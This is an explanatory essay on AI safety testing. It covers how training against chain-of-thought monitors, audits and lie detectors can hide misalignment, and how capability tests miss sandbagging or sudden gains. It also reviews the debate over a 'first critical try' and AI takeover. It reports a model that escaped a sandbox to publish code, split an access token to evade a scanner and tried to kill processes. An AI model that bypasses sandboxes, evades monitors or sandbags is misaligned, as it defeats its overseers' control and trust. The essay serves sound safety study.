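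The review describes a kind of damage that these checks could miss, where the model could learn to stop mentioning a particular goal while the general measure stayed the same. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down each time, only about 15 attempts in a million would be affected. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) A run the size of R1-Zero's would include about 80 such attempts. OpenAI's run was probably far larger, but its size is a commercial secret.

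Redwood Research put the chance that the grading had suppressed evidence of this kind at roughly 3%. OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about the affected models. That assessment depends partly on trusting OpenAI, which didn't share the evidence for some of its reassuring claims. The reviewer also thought that a model with suppressed goals would probably still reveal a harmful plan in its reasoning when it tried to carry one out. Developers would mainly lose an early warning that the model was misaligned.

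Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning in Claude Mythos's training to the reward calculation and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. A developer may therefore be training against a test it believes it has kept out of training.

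*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even when graders see only the final outputs. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, in which case rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning.

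### Problems that training hides

John Wentworth made a broader version of this argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults, but they also stop the software from reporting others. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as many problems as before, and probably more over time, because nobody can see what needs fixing.

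Wentworth thinks training on human feedback works the same way. People overlook some mistakes systematically, so training that rewards whatever looks good to them will favour those mistakes. This can happen with weak models and without any intention to deceive. He fears that a company will notice a problem in advance, train the model until it can no longer see the problem, and never deal with the cause.

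He also argues that some dangers go unnoticed because nobody thinks to test for them. In one of his examples, a person asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works perfectly, and publishes the plans without asking whether the design could be turned into a bomb. A real case is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but caused harm that became clear only after decades of widespread use. Retraining a model against the same tests would not reveal either kind of problem, even if the training did not weaken the tests.

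*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts that training on tests can hide misbehaviour but disagrees about how far the danger extends. It observes that developers already train on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that the resulting models are honest and helpful in most contexts. It also quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that all training rewards some stand-in for what developers want. If so, developers have to decide which tests to train on and which to hold out. The post dates from April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, so its optimism about current models deserves somewhat less weight.

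A test held out from retraining can catch many of the misaligned models that the original audit now misses. In the example where retraining had reduced the audit's catch rate to 50%, a passing model had an 11% chance of being misaligned. If the developer then uses a new audit that played no part in the retraining and catches 90% of the remaining misaligned models, the chance for a model that passes both falls to 1.2%. If the new audit shares some of the old one's blind spots and catches only half of the remaining misaligned models, the chance is 5.9%. Anthropic also considers it more desirable to add new tests late in the process when a developer has needed more rounds of retraining. But once engineers start retraining in response to the new audit, its catch rate begins to fall too.

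How a developer trains a model on a test affects whether related tests will still work afterwards. One such test is a probe, a small program trained to recognise a concept such as deception from a model's internal activity. Nanda thinks developers who train against a fixed probe can probably build a new one that works afterwards. He worries more about updating the probe every hundred training steps or so, because the model may then learn internal representations that no probe can easily read.

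Some experiments suggest that accurate or varied tests are harder to evade. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes one in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide security flaws in code. When a monitor checked only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws. When a monitor also read the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the flaws were harmless. When Anthropic trained the model against both monitors at once, it could not use its reasoning to hide flaws better without alerting the monitor that read it.

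FAR.AI, a research organisation, trained models with a lie detector. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning came to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or when training strongly penalised drifting from an honest starting model. Even a lie rate just under 25% would be far too high for many uses. More capable models could find ways around the detector that these models did not, so the accuracy a detector needs may differ for them.

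The other reply to Wentworth is to address the cause of misbehaviour instead of penalising its signs. The developer might fix the environment that rewarded cheating, as Jose and Stastny did with their coding tasks, or work out which general principle the model violated and train it on that principle.

Removing visible examples of misbehaviour is less dependable. According to the 2026 post, MacDiarmid and colleagues took attempts from a model that had learned to cheat, filtered out the ones that contained cheating, and trained another model on the rest. The second model still cheated and was misaligned. Either something in the apparently honest attempts must have passed on the trait, or the filter missed some of the cheating.

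Developers can also learn that their tests no longer work. In an example from Anthropic, a developer examines a model's internal activity and finds it reasoning carefully about how to evade several of the behavioural tests. Retraining the model until it passes those tests would then be a mistake, and the developer would first need tests that the model could not evade. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* supports training out careless work and reward hacking, but says a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

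## Testing for a capability after the training that produced it

A test result describes a model as it was on the day of the test. Training may change the model the next day, and employees may already be using it for real work. Most developers check for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon, at set points in a model's development. The argument against relying on these checks has four steps:

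1. Training can give a model a dangerous capability between two tests.
2. The model can do harm with that capability before the next test.
3. The next test may miss the capability.
4. Testing after each stage of training therefore leaves a period of unmeasured risk.

Steps 1 and 2 are enough to show that such a period can exist, and a missed capability makes it longer. The size of the risk depends on how fast capabilities grow, how much access the model has during that period, and how good the tests are, so the argument alone does not show that the risk is large.

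### How suddenly capabilities appear

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities appear this way, failing to find one in a model is only weak evidence that the next model will lack it.

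Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of measure produces many of these jumps. An arithmetic answer usually counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model's chance of getting each one right rises steadily:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all ten are right |
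|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The right-hand column alone shows almost nothing and then a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jumps in arithmetic performance largely became smooth curves.

This is useful to forecasters, because they can often see progress before a model completes a task. It is less reassuring about harm, because a break-in that takes ten steps works only if all ten succeed. The damage therefore follows the right-hand column, however smoothly the underlying skill improves. A developer who counts only completed attacks could see the success rate jump from 3% to 35% between two tests. A developer who also scores the separate steps would see the success rate per step rise from 70% to 90%, and the 70% would have been a reason to worry at the first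 test.

RL makes it harder to judge when to retest a model because it can change the model a great deal with little compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL, but the run used so little compute compared with pretraining that a rule requiring a new test whenever total compute doubled would never have applied.

A model can also become more capable after training ends, when people find better ways to use it. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, commented on an early draft of OpenAI's safety framework that within a year of a model's release, people would probably have better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods than any the evaluators had tried.

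Some results of RL are predictable. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to their models' accuracy:

accuracy = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute needed to reach half of the total improvement, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted accuracy over the next 50,000.

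The prediction concerned average accuracy on mathematics questions similar to those in training. A developer who trains a model on coding and wants to know whether it will learn to break into networks needs a forecast for a different skill. If the model almost never succeeds at that skill early on, the developer has no curve to fit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

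Steady growth can also carry a model a long way between tests. Suppose the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months:

growth between tests = 2^(months between tests ÷ 4)

In a six-month gap between tests, the length of task a model can do could grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A model that could do an eight-hour task at one test could do a 23-hour task, nearly three working days, by the next. The factor is 1.7 for a three-month gap and 1.2 for a one-month gap. Step 1 of the argument therefore holds even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every jump.

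### Risk before release

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a model just before release comes too late to manage some of the main risks. Before then, somebody could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could take harmful actions during internal use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, adds that merely possessing a model with hazardous capabilities can be risky if the company cannot protect the model's parameters from theft.

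Some models never reach a release test because the company never releases them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic assessed Model 2 in its August report, but a rule tied only to public release would not have required that assessment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. Such a pause protects the public from misuse of those models but does not in itself restrict how employees use them.

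OpenAI's Astra shows how a safeguard can come after the capability it is meant to guard against. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out from preliminary tests that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

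OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates this finding to 7 August. The company did not require monitoring whenever Astra used tools until then. Its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and the most advanced RL runs and did not cover every use of tools. Astra may therefore have had the capability for some time while using tools unmonitored. OpenAI has not linked any harm to this period, and it says Astra took no part in the Hugging Face breach.

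A dangerous capability does harm only if the model has an opportunity to use it and a person or the model's own training leads it to do so. A model in a sandbox without a network connection can do little before its next test, but a model deployed internally has more opportunities. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. These cases show that a model can affect outsiders before or without a release, but they do not show that late testing caused the incidents.

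### Why tests miss capabilities

A test shows what the testers managed to get a model to do. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and a test under-elicits when the model would have done better with better preparation. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests may score zero on a task it knows how to do. Testers may also give it too little time, a poor prompt or the wrong tools. METR's comparison describes the usual remedies, which include fine-tuning the model to stop refusing and training it on the task itself. Seven of the twelve policies compared included a commitment to remedies of this kind.

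A short test can also miss an attack that rarely succeeds, but a real attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined how Anthropic judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so they could no longer show how capable it was. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. People who work with a model every day may notice abilities that no test covers, but a survey of 16 employees is weak evidence for a decision about catastrophic risk.

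A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do so only during tests, it has to recognise when it is being tested. In its August report, Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities.

Developers can accidentally encourage sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in use. SaferAI considered a developer who finds that a model exceeds a capability limit, rewinds the run, changes the training and repeats this until the model scores below the limit. This may remove the capability, but it may also select a model that sandbags, much as repeated retraining can select misaligned models that pass an audit.

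Fine-tuning a model on the tested task can expose some sandbagging. RL can bring out a hidden skill if the model uses it in even a small share of attempts. If the model never uses it, testers have to supply examples of good solutions, which is hard when few people have the skill. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) still classed sandbagging as an area for research, one that lacked the mature evaluations OpenAI had for biology and cyberattacks.

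How much a missed capability matters depends on how soon the next test comes. Suppose a capability appears at a random moment between two tests. On average, half the interval passes before the next test, and every miss adds a whole interval. If each test independently catches the capability with probability c, the average delay before anyone finds it is:

average delay = T ÷ 2 + T × (1 − c) ÷ c

T is the time between tests.

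| Time between tests | Test always catches it | Test catches it 90% of the time | Test catches it 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 3.7 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.8 months | 4.5 months |
| 1 month | 0.5 months | 0.6 months | 1.5 months |

Frequent testing makes up for a weak test only if the misses are independent. If a test misses a capability because the testers never gave the model a web browser, the same test will miss it again next month.

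### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model with failures that all of the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI had trained the model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The failures appeared after a limited group of employees began using the model under monitoring.

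One incident occurred in an internal OpenAI evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to reduce the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) towards the end of training. OpenAI had told it to post results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which called for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A sandbox blocked its access to outside sites, so it searched for a flaw in the sandbox, found one after an hour and published its result. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

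In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked it because its code contained an access token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in the code the scanner checked. The model openly wrote that it did this to get around the scanner. Every step of such a plan could pass a check that examines each action separately.

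The length of the work explains why shorter tests missed these problems. A 30-minute test would have ended before the model found the flaw in the sandbox. Longer work also gives a model more chances to break a rule. OpenAI's models were worse at remembering their instructions during long attempts, so the risk per hour may also have risen over time.

OpenAI paused access and turned the observed failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

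The replay covered few cases, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. In one of the failures that OpenAI rated as minor, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, and the rating seems to reflect that outcome more than what the model tried to do.

OpenAI regards the episode as evidence for iterative deployment, since no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Limited internal use did reveal the faults before more people had access, but the model had already acted outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, yet other contestants had seen the method and used it in a series of record-setting entries. This did no obvious harm because the method was useful, but stolen data or instructions for an attack would have been just as hard to take back.

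### Test intervals in company policies

Early safety policies tied tests to increases in effective compute. In its 2023 draft framework, OpenAI aimed to test at every doubling. Anthropic called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in the first version of its framework, from May 2024.

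The difference between these intervals matters if a capability develops quickly. SaferAI preferred OpenAI's interval because in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged over a fivefold increase in computing. Testing at every doubling would put at least two tests within such a transition, and testing at every fourfold increase would put at least one. With a sixfold interval, one test could come before the transition and the next after it.

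Effective compute also has to be converted into time. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the example of computing and algorithmic efficiency each improving threefold, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. If that happened every year, effective compute would double in 3.8 months, quadruple in 7.6 months and grow sixfold in 9.8 months. If progress were twice as fast, each interval would be half as long, but a calendar rule with a six-month gap would not adjust, so it would allow effective compute to grow ninefold instead of threefold.

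Companies have largely stopped using the amount of computing to set the interval between tests. OpenAI explained in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests had to keep up. Anthropic had faced the same problem earlier. Its old policy also called for a new assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods, because it had no way to express those gains in effective compute.

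| Company | Early interval | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every 2x in effective compute | Before public release of each frontier model, and for internal agents that substantially extend the frontier |
| Anthropic | 4x, or six months of accumulated improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months, with an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
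| Google DeepMind | Every 6x | Before the first public release of a new model, with checks for major changes after later post-training runs |

Other companies have kept fixed intervals. According to METR's comparison, the South Korean company Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Microsoft checks for early signs of dangerous capabilities during and after pretraining, before deployment, and at least every six months.

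The later rules fit modern training better but give outsiders less to check, because they depend on a judgement that risk is "significantly greater" rather than on a measurable doubling of computing. Anthropic's 30-day period also starts when the company makes that judgement, which may be some time after the model acquired the capability.

The information in published reports is older still. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay he now considers long. If Anthropic leaves six months between reports, the public's information could be seven months old before the next one appears. At a doubling time of four months, capabilities would grow about 3.4 times in that period.

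The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models combines frequent light tests with less frequent full assessments. Companies that sign it agree to run light tests, which may be automatic, at trigger points they choose. These can depend on time, training compute, stage of development or the tools and access a model has. Companies must also do a full assessment at least before putting a model on the market. If the model is among a company's most capable on the market, the company must update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months.

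The light tests are the part of the Code that could catch a capability during training, and their value depends on the triggers each company picks. California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Closing the gap

A developer can leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. The margin has to cover growth until the next test and the time needed to prepare safeguards. If capability doubles every d months, tests are T months apart and safeguards take r months to prepare:

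alert level = dangerous level ÷ 2^((T + r) ÷ d)

If a developer tests every six months, needs two months to prepare and expects capability to double every four months, the alert level is a quarter of the dangerous level. If the danger began with 40-hour tasks, the developer would have to act once a model could do 10-hour tasks. This margin would be too small if capability actually doubled every two months, because a model just below the alert level at one test would reach the dangerous level four months later, two months before the next test.

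Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. The company may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress speeds up. It may also update a threshold that a model has reached if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but a company under commercial pressure could keep making the same judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the policy, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

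Forecasts could help a developer avoid training a dangerous model. SaferAI recommends "risk scaling laws", which would use smaller models to predict when a capability will cross a threshold. Work by Khatri and colleagues suggests that this can succeed for a skill that developers measure throughout training. For rare and complex skills, a forecast is more useful for prompting early tests than for justifying a decision to skip one.

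Testing during training shortens the delay before a capability is found, but a checkpoint from the middle of a run is harder to test well. A model that has not yet learned to follow instructions may fail a test because it does not do what the testers ask. Testers can fine-tune a copy first, but doing so at every checkpoint would be expensive. The timing of tests also matters, because in a run that uses the same amount of computing each day, the last doubling of total computing takes up the entire second half.

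A practical compromise is to run quick automated tests often and do a thorough study when the scores rise. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert "deep dives" for this reason. A monitor that reads the model's attempts during RL may also detect a new ability before the next formal test, but only if the training tasks give the model a chance to use it.

Safeguards set in advance do not require anyone to detect the capability in time. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level and during development for those at the "Critical" level, but someone still has to test a model to learn which level it has reached. With Astra, OpenAI applied its strictest security rules once it could no longer rule out the Critical level, without waiting for proof. This put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, although OpenAI still made the change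 in response to a test.

A developer can avoid waiting for test results by applying the same protections to every new frontier model from the start of training. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took the view that frontier training should have no live internet access. Protecting every model from the start costs more and slows research, and it usually guards against capabilities the model doesn't have. Google DeepMind's framework is less strict. When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, such as cyberattacks, the company requires measures against that misuse only for external deployment, although its security rules for the model's parameters also apply during development.

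A company can also lack a safeguard without realising it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons did not run on these contractor conversations until April 2026. Developers therefore have to test safeguards as well as models. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training systems and reach the internet. If they fail, the company learns that the containment holds against current models, but the next training run may produce a model that is better at escaping.

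## Errors that leave no chance to learn

A missed capability does less damage if the developer can repair the harm and try again. OpenAI could patch its systems after the Hugging Face breach and tighten its rules for later training. An error that killed everyone, or permanently took control away from people, would leave nobody able to make repairs. Some researchers therefore conclude that trial and error cannot make the most powerful future systems safe.

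### The argument from the critical try

The argument's premises and conclusion are:

1. Developers will eventually build an AI system that could cause unrecoverable harm if it tried.
2. Whether the system tries will then depend on the dispositions that training has given it.
3. If it tries and succeeds, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.
4. What developers learned from weaker systems may not hold for this one.
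5. Therefore, developers cannot learn by trial and error to get this step right.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people cannot rely on trial and error to manage existential risks, which he defined as those whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People have learned to manage epidemics, industrial accidents and wars because these have happened many times. They cannot learn about existential disasters this way, so they have to foresee them and pay for prevention before seeing any harm. One possible disaster on Bostrom's list is a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, whose makers mistakenly give it the wrong goals.

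Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied the point to training in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Reinforcement learning (RL) corrects a behaviour after the model has produced it. Developers cannot let a system kill its operators, give that behaviour a low score and update the parameters. They have to train the system to be safe while it is too weak to do such harm, and that training has to remain effective as the system becomes stronger.

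Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that early fixes will last. A more intelligent system has more options, so new problems can appear and old ones can return. Some problems may arise only once a system sees a real chance to replace its operators. Another possible problem is deliberate deception, in which a system behaves well so that its developers will leave its goals alone. With no other information, Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the problems would first appear after deception does. To study those later problems in advance, researchers would have to predict them all, produce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still worked in stronger ones.

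He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find methods that solve the problem within a hundred years. But he expects that two years after one developer can build a system able to destroy the world, five others will be able to build one too, which leaves little time for caution.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. "Before" is the period when AI cannot kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "After" is when it can. They compare testing a system Before to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be safe as the real dictator of a country. The townspeople can still overpower him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

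Researchers could try to test a weaker system by tricking it into believing it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system researchers can fool differs from one they can't, and that a system told about a weapon differs from one that has built it. Researchers could also study a system's internal activity, but applying the results to a superintelligence would require a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and nobody could test that theory beforehand. Using several superintelligences to police each other would also have to work the first time.

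### Whether a critical try is avoidable

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out that much of this argument applies to harmless activities too. Somebody who drinks from a bottle of water is making a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison. A small scientific experiment near a supervolcano is a critical try for everyone if there is any chance it could set off an eruption. Nobody could learn from either failure, but both actions are reasonable because failure is so unlikely. The lack of a second chance is therefore frightening only if there is some reason to expect the first attempt to fail.

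Carlsmith adds that a risky decision does not always call for skill. Researchers might think there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming when in fact their kind of training never produces schemers. They would then be safe however they proceeded. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, before which some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to make decisions with the knowledge they have at the time.

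The first premise may also be false, at least for a single system. Carlsmith uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying, and distinguishes four types:

| Type | What a takeover would require | How people might prevent the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acts alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
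| Coordination | Several agents act together | Rely less on AI agents for defence, and stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power at about the same time without coordinating | Blocking communication is not enough, so this is the hardest type to prevent |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a longer period without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before the next |

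Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent ever has a unilateral advantage, which he regards as achievable in principle. But the defences may themselves depend on AI. A company might need one superintelligent agent to protect its network from another, and all such agents together could then overpower humanity even if none could do so alone. Defensive tools that are not agents and have properties people can verify would reduce this dependence. If development continues unabated, Carlsmith expects that some group of agents will probably gain a coordination advantage eventually.

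Agents can also be hard to isolate from one another. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, models that lost access to one channel for passing messages found another within days.

Uncoordinated agents might still act at the same time. A war or natural disaster could simultaneously improve many agents' chances of seizing power. One agent's open rebellion could have the same effect, and others might join in to share the gains.

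The second premise needs a qualification for groups of agents. If one agent could take over alone, people would depend entirely on its choosing not to. If a takeover required several agents to coordinate, barriers to communication between them would also give people some protection, even if every agent was willing to take part.

The third premise covers only takeover attempts that succeed, since people could learn a great deal from catching an AI system in a failed one. But Carlsmith notes that an advantage is a matter of degree, so successive systems may each be more likely to succeed than the last, and people may not know which one is the first critical try.

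Developers can also make a critical try without relying on a model's good intentions. For example, they might release a model because tests suggest it cannot carry out some catastrophic act. If those tests failed to draw out the model's full abilities, the mistake could be fatal. One commenter on Carlsmith's post thought the most likely near-term danger was that people would gradually lose meaningful control before any AI system had a decisive advantage. In that case, the critical step would be starting a process that people could not stop or would choose not to stop.

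A Lawfare review of the 2025 book identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, go further, objecting that the book offers little evidence for the claim in its title. They run an AI company that critics accuse of endangering the world, so they have an interest in the answer, but it is fair to ask for evidence. The chance that a first critical try will fail depends heavily on what developers can learn beforehand.

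### Whether lessons carry over

People sometimes succeed at difficult projects on the first try. In Carlsmith's example, the moon landing, engineers learned enough from similar, lower-stakes problems to be reasonably confident. He thinks the main worry about AI is that developers cannot learn enough this way, which he distinguishes from the claim that they have only one chance.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had drawn the same distinction in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people must get the first critical try right, but thinks they can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He says Yudkowsky often conflates the need to succeed on the first critical try with an inability to learn beforehand. *AGI Ruin* concedes that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, so the disagreement is about how useful that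 information will be.

Christiano expects repeated trial and error to be very useful because developers can train a model continuously as it becomes more capable, so they never need to make a method work across one drastic leap in intelligence. He also thinks training works against models that hide their abilities, because a model that holds back scores worse than one that does impressive work. Developers should therefore see models do things that are only slightly less impressive before any model can build something catastrophic.

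He also rejects the argument that deception will hide half of the problems. He reasons that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can go on to study the other problems. If they don't, they will fail even if they discover the others. Hidden problems therefore affect the overall chance of success less than Yudkowsky's guess suggests.

Christiano is less hopeful about institutions. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one.

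Vanessa Kosoy replied in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) that experiments are most valuable when a theory explains how far their results extend, and that alignment research has no such theory. She expects researchers to learn something from more powerful systems, but perhaps not enough in time. She also disputes the claim that training prevents models from hiding their abilities. A model trained on a subject with plenty of data and then used on one with very little could deliberately fail at the second, where training has had less chance to penalise failure.

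Kosoy also repeats Yudkowsky's argument that unknown factors should lower engineers' confidence in a design. If engineers overlook something important in a rocket's design, what they missed is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to improve its fuel efficiency. This argument is persuasive if only a few designs work, but less so if training produces acceptable dispositions by default. Whether it does is one of the points in dispute.

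In 2025 the debate turned to whether gradual progress would help. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, objected that the book discusses reactors and spacecraft that had accidents but not the many that worked. The book compares AI progress to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a reward until the top one explodes and kills everyone. Barak thinks experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold of this kind.

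In the discussion below the post, Barak described a long sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more work. If their alignment were failing, he would expect to see increasingly large failures well before a model could kill everyone. A model would give no warning only if it cared solely about taking over the world, identified with its successors and waited several generations for one of them to act. It would also have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak conceded that people might explain the warnings away, but they would then have had many chances to learn and missed them all.

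Yudkowsky answered that gradual change does not remove the need to generalise from failures people can observe to failures that kill the observers. Another commenter argued similarly that developers can improve a monitor each time it misses something, but they find out whether it can catch a real takeover only when a system is able to attempt one. If the monitor fails then, they cannot improve it and try again.

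A different commenter replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The two settings differ, but that does not show that the difference affects the machine. *A Closer Look at Before and After* gives an example in which a change of setting does matter. Newton's theory made accurate predictions in countless experiments, but it would have given an engineer the wrong predictions for a payload sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Neither comparison gives a reason to think that AI resembles one case more than the other.

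How much warning people get depends partly on how patient misaligned systems are. If the systems attempt a takeover whatever their chance of success, people could expect nine failures for every success at a 10% chance, one failure for every success at 50%, and about one failure for every 19 successes at 95%. In that case, gradual progress would provide warnings, because early attempts would usually fail. But a system that understood its odds might wait until they were good, and people might see no failed attempts at all. One commenter suggested that a system might act at a 10% chance anyway if it expected stronger rivals to replace it.

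The models behind the incidents of 2026 broke out of sandboxes and attacked outside systems while the consequences were still recoverable, which supports Barak's prediction that failures would become visible early. But much of this behaviour served an immediate task or score, so it is weak evidence about a system that would patiently conceal long-term aims. A model can also behave well in one setting and very badly in another, as Hacker-Opus did. It behaved well when it had no obvious grader to satisfy, but researchers could still create the setting in which it behaved badly and observe it there.

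Several researchers had become more optimistic before those incidents. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in early 2026, quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He argued that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because progress has been smooth and no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. His argument is mainly against the first premise, and it does not cover groups of agents that gain an advantage together.

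Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that companies can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. His colleague Evan Hubinger thinks "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them, provide a good testing ground for this. Yet both said the hardest part, overseeing systems more capable than people, is still to come. Leike called the present stage "easy mode". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also expects many methods to stop working once models are far beyond human ability.

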